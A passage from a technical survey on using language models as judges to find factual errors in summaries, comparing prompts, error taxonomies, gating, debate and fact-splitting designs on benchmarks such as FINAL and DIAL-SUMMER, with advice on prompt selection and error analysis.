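The chain-of-thought prompts differ from the others in more than reasoning. The two zero-shot and two few-shot prompts explicitly instruct the judge to ignore omissions, but the two chain-of-thought prompts don't. One chain-of-thought prompt also leaves out the instruction to answer "None". A cleaner test of reasoning would add "think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt and change nothing else.

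GPT-4o's few-shot recall of 0.56 is the highest of its three scores, but two of the three worked examples in the few-shot prompt also appeared in the prompt GPT-4o was given earlier to suggest errors for the gold list. Because the prompts were so similar, GPT-4o may have repeated some of its own suggestions.

Still, an average gain of 0.14 over zero-shot prompts is large, and all four models improved. Reasoning may help more with listing errors than with yes/no verdicts, since a yes/no judge can stop at the first error. Reasoning prompts helped little or not at all in the yes/no experiments described below, which fits this explanation, although those experiments used different models and data.

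These results are also two years old. Many newer models reason before they answer even without being told to, so adding "think step by step" may now change little. On SHAM-Bench's summaries, GPT-5-mini's span score rose by only 0.024 with reasoning.

The choice of prompt can still matter a lot for newer models. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 with three prompts. In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.02 with the first prompt, 0.62 with the second and 0.67 with the third, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. When a model scores near zero with one prompt but does well with two others, there is good reason to check the prompt and the raw answers before blaming the model.

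### Naming the types of error

A prompt can also name the kinds of error to look for. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, tested this with a prompt called FacTax. It defines five types of error:

- a wrong action or relation
- a wrong person, thing or attribute
- a wrong time, duration or place
- a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing
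- an addition that the source doesn't support

The judge reasons about which error types are present, and the summary counts as consistent if the judge finds none. Xu and colleagues compared FacTax with two earlier prompts, using GPT-3.5-turbo for all three. They also tried FacTax on windows of about 30 words. The first three rows show balanced accuracy, and the last two show correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100.

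| Summaries | Plain yes/no prompt | Step-by-step prompt | FacTax | FacTax in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 60.0 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| BBC news | 69.4 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Dialogues | 66.9 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| Government reports | 41.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 48.4 |
| Stories | 44.6 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

The error types helped on news, especially on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but FacTax did worse than the plain prompt on dialogues. None of its types specifically covers who spoke or in what order, which may be part of the reason. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the error types may not explain the whole difference. In a follow-up on news and dialogues, adding examples of each type raised the average by only 0.06 points. Xu and colleagues suspected that examples could bias the model towards finding errors.

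A judge that detects an error often can't classify it. With FacTax, GPT-4o named at least one correct type for 76.3% of inconsistent dialogue summaries, but the exact set for only 9.8%. It often added types that the annotators hadn't marked. By contrast, *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that models tend to name one dominant type and may miss others in the same text. A list of types is therefore more useful as a reminder of what to check than as a set of labels for the judge to assign.

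In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) developed another set of error types for summaries of interviews and council meetings. The set includes opinions stated as facts, faulty reasoning and subtle shifts in meaning. They used these types to annotate errors and analyse which ones judges missed, but left the types out of their judge prompts. *DIAL-SUMMER* later included them in a prompt.

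### DIAL-SUMMER

*DIAL-SUMMER* gives more recent evidence, including results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dataset has 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with a summary by Llama 3.3 70B. The summaries contain 835 sentences in total. Two annotators checked each summary for every type of error, marked the sentences where it occurred and explained their decisions. The researchers then settled the annotators' disagreements. About 70% of the summaries contain at least one hallucination.

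The judges received worked examples and had to give a reason and a yes/no answer for every sentence. If a judge flagged any sentence, the whole summary counted as inconsistent. The researchers sampled five answers from each judge and combined them.

*DIAL-SUMMER* compares four prompts that define a hallucination differently. The basic prompt mentions only contradictions and new information, while the others list the error types from TofuEval, FineSurE or *DIAL-SUMMER* itself. The table cells show balanced accuracy on whole summaries, then on single sentences.

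| Error types in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.1 / 58.6 | 65.4 / 58.4 | 64.4 / 60.4 | 60.1 / 56.3 |
| TofuEval | 62.9 / 59.8 | 64.8 / 59.6 | 63.8 / 61.9 | 61.3 / 55.4 |
| FineSurE | 67.2 / 59.9 | 66.5 / 59.7 | 57.4 / 61.8 | 60.9 / 55.3 |
| *DIAL-SUMMER* | 67.2 / 60.6 | 68.4 / 62.5 | 61.0 / 63.3 | 63.3 / 56.5 |

GPT-5 and Claude scored 3 to 8 points higher on whole summaries than on individual sentences. Some of the difference may come from cases where a model correctly judged a summary inconsistent but flagged the wrong sentence. The best score on sentences was only 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

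Every judge got its best sentence-level score with *DIAL-SUMMER*'s own error types, but the average gain over the basic prompt was only 2.3 points. On whole summaries, the average gain was 0.9 points, while the error types from TofuEval and FineSurE lowered the average score by about a point. These summary-level differences could easily be noise, because only about 57 summaries are free of hallucinations, which puts the margin of error on a summary-level score at around 7 points.

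The comparison also favours *DIAL-SUMMER*'s types because the annotators used the same definitions. For example, they counted it as a hallucination when a summary reported two turns in the wrong order. A judge with the basic prompt might detect the wrong order but reasonably find no contradiction. Telling the judge what the annotators counted as errors is useful and may explain some of the gain, but it doesn't make the judge better at reading the source.

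The researchers also wrote a separate prompt for each type of error. The table gives sentence-level balanced accuracy for the types that concern what the summary says. The examples come from a conversation about a steak and mushroom recipe.

| Error type | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn order | Two turns change places | 64.9 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 52.6 |
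| Wrong speaker | The assistant, not the person, calls the recipe yummy | 69.9 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 55.9 |
| Distorted viewpoint | The assistant searches, when it only said that it was searching | 86.7 | 76.1 | 65.1 | 63.5 |
| Wrong link | Roasted potatoes, when the beets were roasted | 66.8 | 57.3 | 51.7 | 56.8 |
| Changed meaning | Tofu instead of mushroom | 58.7 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 50.3 |
| Invented conversation | A request for a side of greens | 65.6 | 66.0 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
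| Added explanation | The person was probably hungry | 72.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

Changed meaning was the hardest error type for GPT-5 and Claude. They scored only 55.0% and 51.6% on whole summaries, even though the prompt covered only this type. The researchers suspect that the judges tolerate more changes than the annotators did, and they describe their own labels as moderately harsh.

The definition may also be part of the problem. It covers exaggeration, questions rewritten as statements, misread idioms and any other change of meaning, so it gives the judge little guidance on where to look. The judges wrote reasons for their answers, but the researchers didn't evaluate them. Reading the reasons in a sample of the missed cases would help show whether the judges failed to detect a change or detected it but classed it as harmless.

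These experiments support naming error types when the types fit the kind of text and match the annotators' rules. A borrowed list may do nothing or make results worse, and a broad category such as "changed meaning" is probably too vague to help much. In the bridge example, "check whether each number matches the source" would be a more useful instruction than "look for intrinsic errors".

### How much text to check at once

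The amount of text a judge checks at once can matter as much as the error types. In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whole summaries and, separately, one sentence at a time. Combining the sentence verdicts gave a balanced accuracy 3 to 18 points higher than judging whole summaries, depending on the type of meeting and topic.

Xu and colleagues found that their windows also helped most on long summaries, but that single sentences weren't always better than longer windows, because a judge may not know who "she" or "they" refers to without the surrounding text. *DIAL-SUMMER*'s format is a sensible compromise, since the judge sees the whole summary but must answer for each sentence.

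FINAL's summaries are one sentence long, so its results can't show how well a judge lists errors in a page of text. For long summaries, a prompt that asks the judge to list the errors in each sentence, in order, would be worth testing.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so some verdicts changed between identical runs when Haldar and Hockenmaier tested LLM judges on SummaC. The table shows agreement between three runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and balanced accuracy. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

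| Judge | Agreement between runs | Single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

A majority vote was 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a single run. Switching off sampling, so that the model always picks the most likely word, makes the answers repeatable. This lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with the single-run averages, no more than the normal variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier describe it as reducing performance. The main drawback is that repeated runs no longer give different answers to vote on.

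Adding ten worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both never changed a judge's majority-vote accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and agreement between runs stayed almost the same. Two of the three judges already reason without being asked, which may explain why asking for it didn't help.

All of these prompts may also have shared a bad definition of inconsistency. The basic SummaC prompt lists missing key points as a type of inconsistency, although omissions aren't errors under most of SummaC's labels. A judge that followed this instruction would reject correct summaries, and asking it to reason more carefully wouldn't fix that.

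Variation between runs matters much more on small datasets. If Qwen3-32B calls about half of the summaries inconsistent, an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on about 10% of all summaries. Over SummaC's 5,212 test summaries, most of these disagreements cancel out. The expected standard deviation in accuracy is about 0.3 points, which matches the measured figure. On 140 summaries, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

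The difference between two prompts, each run once on those 140 summaries, would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. One prompt could easily appear 4 or 5 points better than an equally good one. Lists of errors may vary even more, because a judge can change both which errors it reports and how it divides them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose between wordings on a set of this size and give no measure of variation between runs, so some of their choices may have been close to random.

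Some models' answers vary much more between runs than others'. In TofuEval, GPT-4's kappa between runs was at least 0.90, whether or not it had to explain its answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's kappa on interviews was 0.57 without explanations and 0.44 with them. Prompts that ask for reasons may therefore need more runs, especially with weaker models.

### Choosing a prompt without using the test set

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score makes a judge look better than it is. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. A fair score has to come from summaries that weren't used to choose the prompt.

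FINAL follows this rule when choosing between the two wordings of each prompt, but it compares the three kinds of prompt on the test set. This hardly matters for Claude, whose F1 was 0.11 higher with chain-of-thought than with worked examples. For GPT-4o, the lead was only 0.02, which is too small to settle which kind is better.

The following procedure avoids these problems.

1. Take the definition of an error from the annotation guidelines, and use it in every prompt. State how to treat omissions, true additions and reasonable inferences.

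2. Set aside the test summaries before writing any prompts. Split the data by source document, as Tang and colleagues did, so that summaries of the same text don't end up on both sides. Take worked examples from neither the test set nor the summaries used to compare prompts.

3. Write a small number of prompts, and change one thing at a time. For example, start with a plain request for a list, then add reasoning, worked examples and error types separately. Give every judge the same number of attempts, since a judge with twenty prompts has an unfair advantage over one with two.

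4. Run each prompt at least three times on the development set and average the scores. Read some of the raw answers as well. A program that can't read a judge's list may count it as empty, which looks the same as a judge that found nothing.

5. Choose the measure that fits the purpose. F1 is reasonable for a general comparison, but an editor may prefer the highest recall among prompts with a precision of at least 0.6. Check summaries without errors separately, because a prompt that produces longer lists may also produce more false alarms on them.

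6. Test whether the leading prompt's advantage is real. Draw a random sample of development summaries with replacement, the same size as the original set, and recalculate both prompts' scores. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the leader wins in fewer than 95% of the samples, treat the two as tied and use the cheaper one.

7. Fix the prompt, model version, sampling settings and number of runs, then score the test set. If the plan is to combine several runs, do this in development too. Yes/no answers for each sentence are easy to combine by vote, but free-text lists first need matching to find the errors that appear in most runs.

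8. Report the development scores of every prompt alongside the test score of the chosen one. When a new model replaces the judge, compare the prompts again on the development set, because the best prompt for the old model may be a poor choice for the new one.

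## Detecting first or listing errors directly

A judge that has to list errors sometimes reports them in summaries that have none. One possible remedy is two-step localisation, in which a yes/no classifier, called the gate, first labels the summary consistent or inconsistent. The judge lists errors only if the label is inconsistent. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared this design with direct listing on FINAL. They also tried a pipeline that splits each summary into atomic facts and checks each one separately.

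### Results on FINAL

The researchers tried three gates:

- The judge's own verdict. The same model first reasons step by step and answers whether the summary is consistent.
- TrueTeacher, a separate classifier trained for yes/no consistency checks.
- The true label from the gold annotation. Nobody has this in real use, but it shows how much a perfect gate would help.

Each gate had two versions. In one, the second step used the same chain-of-thought prompt as direct listing. In the other, the prompt added a hint that the summary was inconsistent and no longer offered "None" as an answer.

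The first three columns of figures below are averages over the four models, and the rest give each model's F1.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct listing | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Own gate | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Own gate, hint | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
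| TrueTeacher gate | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| TrueTeacher gate, hint | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| True label | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| True label, hint | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Splitting pipeline | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Every judge did worse with its own gate than with direct listing. With the TrueTeacher gate, each model's F1 stayed within 0.01 of its direct-listing score. Even gating with the true labels raised F1 by only 0.03, so no gate could have helped much on this benchmark. About 80% of FINAL's summaries contain errors, which leaves few clean ones for a gate to filter out.

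### Errors lost at the gate

A gate can only discard the judge's whole list of errors for a summary, including any real ones, so it can't raise recall. With the true label as the gate, each model's recall was the same as with direct listing, because that gate never discards the list for a summary that has an error.

When the judges first checked whether a summary contained any errors and listed them only if it did, their average recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42. They lost about a quarter of the errors they would have found by listing directly. The loss was 20% for GPT-4o, 24% for Claude, 28% for Gemini and 30% for Llama. It was only about 9% when TrueTeacher did the first check instead.

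Precision was higher with the judges' own gates (0.76) than with the true label (0.72), even though the true label is a perfect gate. This is probably because a judge's own gate also blocks some inconsistent summaries. The blocked ones are probably the hardest for the judge, and the ones where its error lists contain more false alarms.

### TrueTeacher

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, wanted to train a classifier on mistakes that summarisation models make, instead of errors that a program inserts. They fine-tuned five sizes of the language model T5 to write summaries and ran them on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A much larger model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent. It labelled 68% of the smallest T5 model's summaries inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest T5 model's. This produced about 1.4 million training examples without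 human labels.

The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these examples and on a dataset that labels whether one text follows from another. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 87.8% on five summary datasets from TRUE. FLAN-PaLM, which is about fifty times larger, reached 84.9%, and T5 trained without the new examples reached 82.7%.

Tuning may explain part of why TrueTeacher lost less than the judges' own gates on FINAL. TrueTeacher returns a score, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose the cut-off with the best yes/no F1 on the development summaries. When most summaries are inconsistent, this favours a cut-off that sends most of them on to the judge. The judges' own yes/no answers had no cut-off to tune. Someone using TrueTeacher on data with fewer errors would need to choose the cut-off again.

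### Asking for a verdict or a list

A model can list a summary's errors but call the same summary consistent when first asked whether it is. To examine this, Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted a summary as inconsistent if the judge listed at least one error. They compared these verdicts with the judge's answers to a direct yes/no question. The judges reasoned step by step in both cases.

Verdicts derived from the error lists had a higher F1 than direct yes/no answers, which had higher precision but lower recall for every model. The researchers suggest that having to find every error makes a model analyse the summary more thoroughly, while a yes/no question makes it more conservative about calling a summary inconsistent.

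Another possible, simpler explanation is that the judge flags more summaries, which improves F1 when most of them contain errors. A prompt that tells the judge to identify errors implies that there are some, and one of the two chain-of-thought wordings doesn't mention "None" as a possible answer. On FINAL, calling every summary inconsistent would give an F1 of 0.89, so balanced accuracy would be a better test of whether listing errors leads to better verdicts.

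The false alarms give some support to this simpler explanation. The true-label gate removes only the lists for clean summaries, so the change in precision shows how many entries those lists contained. If the test set has a proportional share of FINAL's clean summaries, the judges reported an average of about 0.8 false errors per clean summary and 0.4 per inconsistent one.

### Telling the judge that errors exist

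The hint's effect is easiest to assess with the true-label gate, because the hint is then always correct and both versions cover the same summaries. With the hint, average recall rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, while precision fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

Claude's results didn't change with the hint. For every 100 errors in the gold list, GPT-4o found 4 more but raised about 8 more false alarms. Gemini found no additional errors and raised about 9 more false alarms. The hint doesn't show how many errors there are, so a judge that has already found the only one may keep looking and report a false one.

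### Debate with assigned stances

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, use a stronger suggestion. In their system, MADISSE, four copies of a model assess the same summary. The prompt describes two copies as having already called the summary faithful and the other two as having called it unfaithful, regardless of what they would have decided themselves.

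The four then debate for up to three rounds. They read each other's arguments and follow written guidelines, including one that omissions aren't errors. If they still disagree after the last round, more copies of the model read the arguments and vote. The larger version runs three separate debates and takes the majority verdict.

The table compares a single Llama 3 70B judge with three debates between copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the single judge's figure comes first.

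| Summaries | Share inconsistent | Inconsistent summaries missed | Consistent summaries flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings | 37% | 57% / 33% | 7% / 13% | 68.2% / 77.4% |
| Interviews | 44% | 86% / 45% | 1% / 14% | 56.2% / 70.6% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 10% | 79% / 56% | 1% / 6% | 60.2% / 69.0% |
| BBC news | 49% | 47% / 26% | 16% / 24% | 68.1% / 74.7% |

The single judge shows the same caution as the gates on FINAL, and debate reduces it considerably. Most of the improvement depends on the assigned stances, since a debate without them was about as accurate as taking the majority answer from repeated runs of one model.

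The balance of starting stances also affects how readily the debaters flag a summary. In a test with five debaters on the interviews, when three started with the stance "unfaithful", the group missed 37% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 23% of faithful ones. When three started with "faithful", it missed 72% and wrongly flagged 4%.

The improvement in balanced accuracy looks less impressive when errors are rare. Only about 57 of the 558 CNN and Daily Mail summaries are inconsistent. The single judge caught 12 of them and flagged 4 consistent summaries. The debates caught 25 but also flagged 29 consistent summaries, so more than half of the summaries they flagged were consistent.

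Three debates can require 36 answers per summary before any final vote. With GPT-4o-mini on BBC summaries, the debates did no better than a majority vote over 40 independent answers (74.5% versus 74.6%).

A debate might still be better than a single yes/no question for deciding which summaries to search for errors. But Koupaee and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the debating models identified the real errors. A model that has to defend an assigned position will probably invent some of its reasons.

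The arguments did help find ambiguous sentences. Annotators marked 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries as having two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts. Llama 3 identified these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71.4% when given the debate and a list of ambiguity types, compared with 59.3% when given only the list. Identifying such sentences could help decide which summaries a person should check.

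### Splitting the summary into facts

FActScore rates a text by the share of its atomic facts that are supported. Peisakhovsky and colleagues needed a list of errors instead of a score, so they adapted it into three steps:

1. The judge splits the summary into atomic facts, using FActScore's original prompt.
2. It checks each fact against the source and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, it describes every error in that fact.
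3. It looks for descriptions of the same error and keeps only the clearest one.

The last step is necessary because one error can appear in several facts, as "Amazon" does in the Philips summary.

The pipeline's average F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.60 for direct listing. About three-quarters of that gap comes from Gemini, whose recall fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Claude also did worse, while GPT-4o and Llama scored almost the same with both designs.

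These results don't show that splitting itself is harmful, since one of the direct-listing prompts also tells the judge to break the summary into statements, though within a single prompt. The pipeline instead asks for a yes/no answer on each fact before any description, and doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The judge therefore describes an error only if it has already flagged the fact, which may be why the pipeline had slightly higher precision than direct listing and much lower recall.

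The pipeline also requires more computation. A summary with five atomic facts needs seven prompts instead of one, and five of those prompts include the whole source.

### Other comparisons of splitting with direct judging

In an early comparison, *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked atomic facts instead of whole claims, although this cost two to four times as much. Results for smaller fact-checking models were mixed.

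Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare an answer to a question with a reference answer, either as a whole or by splitting it into claims within a single prompt. In one dataset, TruthfulQA, the wrong answers were mostly common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. Splitting raised accuracy on this dataset by about 3 points for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were 1 point or less and could be due to chance. Splitting also used slightly fewer tokens.

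On two other datasets, splitting lowered accuracy by 2 to 16 points. The labels in those datasets penalised incomplete answers, and a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what is missing from it. Omissions aren't factual inconsistencies, so the TruthfulQA result is more relevant to summaries. That test was easy, though, because every correct answer was an exact copy of the reference.

Splitting may work better when each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each claim and marked the evidence for it. Qwen3-14B judged whether the rumours were true.

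| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Smaller claims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 |

The best result required correct labels for the smaller claims, which a real system wouldn't have. When the model received labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, splitting claims without labels or matched evidence reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

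The pipeline on FINAL also compares every fact with the full source. This is probably less of a problem for a single BBC article than for a collection of news reports, but it could matter for summaries of long documents.

The splitting method also matters. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that its own method was more accurate than FActScore-style splitting on all five datasets, by 1 to 22 points, with the same Qwen3-8B models used for both. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, caution that results based on different ways of splitting aren't interchangeable, so FINAL's result for one pipeline may not apply to others.

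A model can split text quite reliably, at least in some fields. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers reviewed 120 split passages by hand. They found problems in 11, most of them minor, and no missing facts. Correcting the problems changed the scores by only 0.006 on average. If splitting works as well on summaries, most of the errors a pipeline misses are lost in the checking or merging steps.

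### How the share of inconsistent summaries changes the result

A gate is more useful when errors are rare. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 summaries and each inconsistent one has two errors. The judge finds 55% of the errors and reports 0.4 false errors per summary, consistent or not. A gate sends the judge 75% of the inconsistent summaries and 10% of the clean ones.

| Share inconsistent | Design | Errors reported | Real errors among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
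|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Direct listing | 1,280 | 880 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 80% | With the gate | 908 | 660 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 10% | Direct listing | 510 | 110 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 10% | With the gate | 149 | 83 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

When 80% of the summaries are inconsistent, the gate removes 152 false alarms but loses 220 real errors. When 10% are inconsistent, it removes 334 false alarms and loses about 28 real errors. A perfect gate would give an F1 of 0.63 in both cases, which would improve the score very little in the first case and double it in the second.

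With these assumptions, direct listing and the gate are equally good when about 34% of summaries are inconsistent. If the judge instead reports 0.8 false errors per clean summary and 0.4 per inconsistent one, as FINAL's results imply, that share rises to about 51%.

Many real collections are near or below these levels. The four datasets that Koupaee and colleagues used range from 10% to 49%. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) report in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* that even among human-written summaries, 37% of the English BBC ones that people reviewed in the XL-Sum dataset contained information that a reader couldn't infer from the article. FINAL's summaries come from a 2020 model, and current summarisers probably make fewer errors, so a gate may be more useful in practice than results on FINAL suggest.

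The example assumes that the accuracy of the judge and gate stays the same as errors become rarer, but a gate would probably catch fewer inconsistent summaries if most had only one error. A newer judge may also raise fewer false alarms on clean summaries, leaving less for the gate to remove.

### Choosing a design

Direct listing is the best starting point. It needs only one prompt per summary, and no usable alternative had a higher average F1 on FINAL. But the models in that test date from 2024, so detecting errors first is still worth testing on development summaries with a realistic share of errors.

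Let p be the number of errors the judge reports without a gate, g the number in the gold list, and s the share of the judge's correct detections that the gate keeps. The gate improves F1 only if it removes more than (1 − s)(p + g) reported errors.

In the example, s is 0.75. When 80% of summaries are inconsistent, the gate must remove more than 0.25 × (1,280 + 1,600) = 720 reported errors, but it removes only 372. When 10% are inconsistent, it must remove more than 178 and removes about 360.

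A hospital might prefer direct listing even when a gate has a better F1, because a missed error could harm a patient. An editor who has to read 510 objections to find 110 real errors would probably be better off with the gate.

If a gate passes the test, a classifier with an adjustable cut-off is better than the judge's own yes/no answer, and the listing prompt should leave out the hint. Splitting is worthwhile when the user needs a verdict on every fact, or when it beats direct listing on the same development summaries. Debate is better suited to yes/no screening, where missing a bad summary is much worse than extra computing and false alarms.

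## Diagnosing missed errors and false alarms

Precision and recall measure how often a judge is wrong, but the right fix depends on the kind of mistake. A judge that overlooks sentences in a long source may do better with shorter passages, while one that accepts any true statement needs a clearer rule about what counts as support. To tell these problems apart, someone has to read a sample of the mistakes and sort them by type.

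### Drawing the sample

Some apparent mistakes come from unreadable output, failed matches or wrong gold annotations, and it is best to set these aside before classifying the rest. For example, GPT-5.4 attributed most of the missed spans in SHAM-Bench to labelling errors.

For FINAL, Peisakhovsky and colleagues randomly sampled 150 missed errors and 100 false alarms from each of their four models and checked the matcher's decisions by hand. For a category that makes up half of the mistakes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points among missed errors and 10 among false alarms, so small differences between categories may be due to chance.

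### Errors the judges missed

The researchers sorted the missed errors into four categories, which they illustrated with the text about Hayabusa2, the Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid.

| Category | Example from a summary | Why it is an error | GPT-4o's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | The craft landed on Ryugu | Correct, but the text doesn't name the asteroid | 102 (68%) |
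| False addition | The craft landed on Bennu | Wrong, and not in the text | 17 (11%) |
| Altered information | The craft "will return" the samples | It has already returned them | 31 (21%), including the next row |
| Wrongly combined information | The samples are for "groundbreaking" research | The text uses that word for the mission, not the research | Counted above |

True additions were the largest category for all four models. They may be harder to detect, or they may just be the most common errors in FINAL. To find out, testers would need to classify a sample of the errors the judge caught and compare miss rates across categories.

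In older data, Cao and colleagues found almost equal numbers of true additions and false or unconfirmed ones in BART's summaries. If FINAL's additions split the same way, we can roughly estimate that GPT-4o missed true ones nearly six times as often as false ones. FINAL's summaries come from a different model, PEGASUS, but their additions would have to be overwhelmingly true to explain such a large gap.

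The gold list may also understate the problem. If GPT-4o accepted a true addition when suggesting candidates for the list, the addition is on the list only if a DeFacto worker noticed it, and workers who knew the fact may have accepted it too.

### Testing the role of prior knowledge

Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspect that judges miss true additions because the information agrees with what the models learned in training. They tested this on GPT-4o in two steps.

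The first step was to test whether GPT-4o could judge the added information from its training alone. For each of the 102 true and 17 false additions it had missed, an annotator wrote a question from the source alone, with the added information as the answer. For instance, if a summary added the date of the first Moon walk, the question was when Neil Armstrong first walked on the Moon and the answer was 20 July 1969. GPT-4o was given only the question and answer, and had to choose "correct" or "incorrect".

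The researchers ran each question ten times, then ten more with the two options swapped, in case the model favoured one position. They averaged the probability of "correct", called P(True). For the true additions, the scores clustered near 1, so GPT-4o accepted most of them as correct. But it may have been just as familiar with the true additions it did flag, so this step can't show that knowledge caused the misses.

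In the second step, annotators replaced the true additions with similar false ones, such as another British city instead of London. GPT-4o detected 88.1% of the resulting errors. The source states neither the original detail nor its replacement, so a judge relying only on the source should have treated them much the same. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's answer depends partly on whether an addition is true.

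The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose these cases because GPT-4o had missed them, so the original detection rate was zero by definition. Judges' answers vary between runs, so rerunning the same prompt on the unchanged summaries would probably catch some of the errors. If a rerun caught 20%, the replacements would account for a rise of 68 points instead of 88.

There was also no matching test on errors that GPT-4o had caught. Testers could replace the false additions it flagged with true ones and count how many of these it missed. If prior knowledge matters as much as the first test suggests, that number should be high.

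A false replacement may also conflict with clues in the source. One worked example in FINAL's prompts describes a fire in Forest Gate that the Met Police investigated. The gold answer treats "east London" as unsupported because the text never mentions it, though many British readers would infer it from those names. "East Manchester" would conflict with both names. GPT-4o may therefore have noticed some true additions and accepted them as reasonable inferences, rather than overlooking them.

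If the judge misses details added in the summary, requiring it to cite a source sentence for every detail may help. If it detects the added details but accepts them, the prompt should state whether an inference may use outside knowledge.

The replacement test covers only one two-year-old model and at most about 100 cases. Even if the researchers altered all 102 true additions, the 95% interval around 88.1% would run from roughly 80% to 93%.

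### False alarms

The researchers sorted false alarms into five categories. In these examples, the judge objects to a correct summary of the same text, in which Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft "has returned" its asteroid samples to Earth.

| Category | The judge's objection | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deduction | The text doesn't say that Hayabusa2 is Japanese | "A Japanese spacecraft" and "the Hayabusa2 probe" are the same craft |
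| Omission | The summary doesn't call the mission a major achievement | A summary can leave this out and still be consistent |
| Overlooked information | The text never says that the samples have returned | It says so directly |
| Overly literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the text has "probe" | Both words fit |
| Invented problem | "Has returned" implies that the landing was recent | It implies no such thing |

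Missed deductions and omissions were the most common. A judge that misses a deduction allows too little inference, which is the opposite of its mistake in accepting "east London". Making a judge's prompt stricter about additions could therefore cause more missed deductions, so anyone who changes this part of the prompt should measure both kinds of mistake.

The false alarms about omissions are more surprising, because the task is to find facts in the summary that the text can't verify. Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to follow instructions. But some of these false alarms may have come from the chain-of-thought prompts, which lack the instruction to ignore omissions, and the error analysis doesn't separate false alarms by prompt. Some of the bad explanations in *SummExecEdit* also focused on omissions, so the problem isn't unique to FINAL.

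One remedy for false alarms about missing details is to make the judge quote the faulty words from the summary. A missing detail has no words to quote, so a program can discard the objection. The judge may still attach the complaint to an unrelated phrase, so a person should read a sample of the remaining objections.

### FHSumBench

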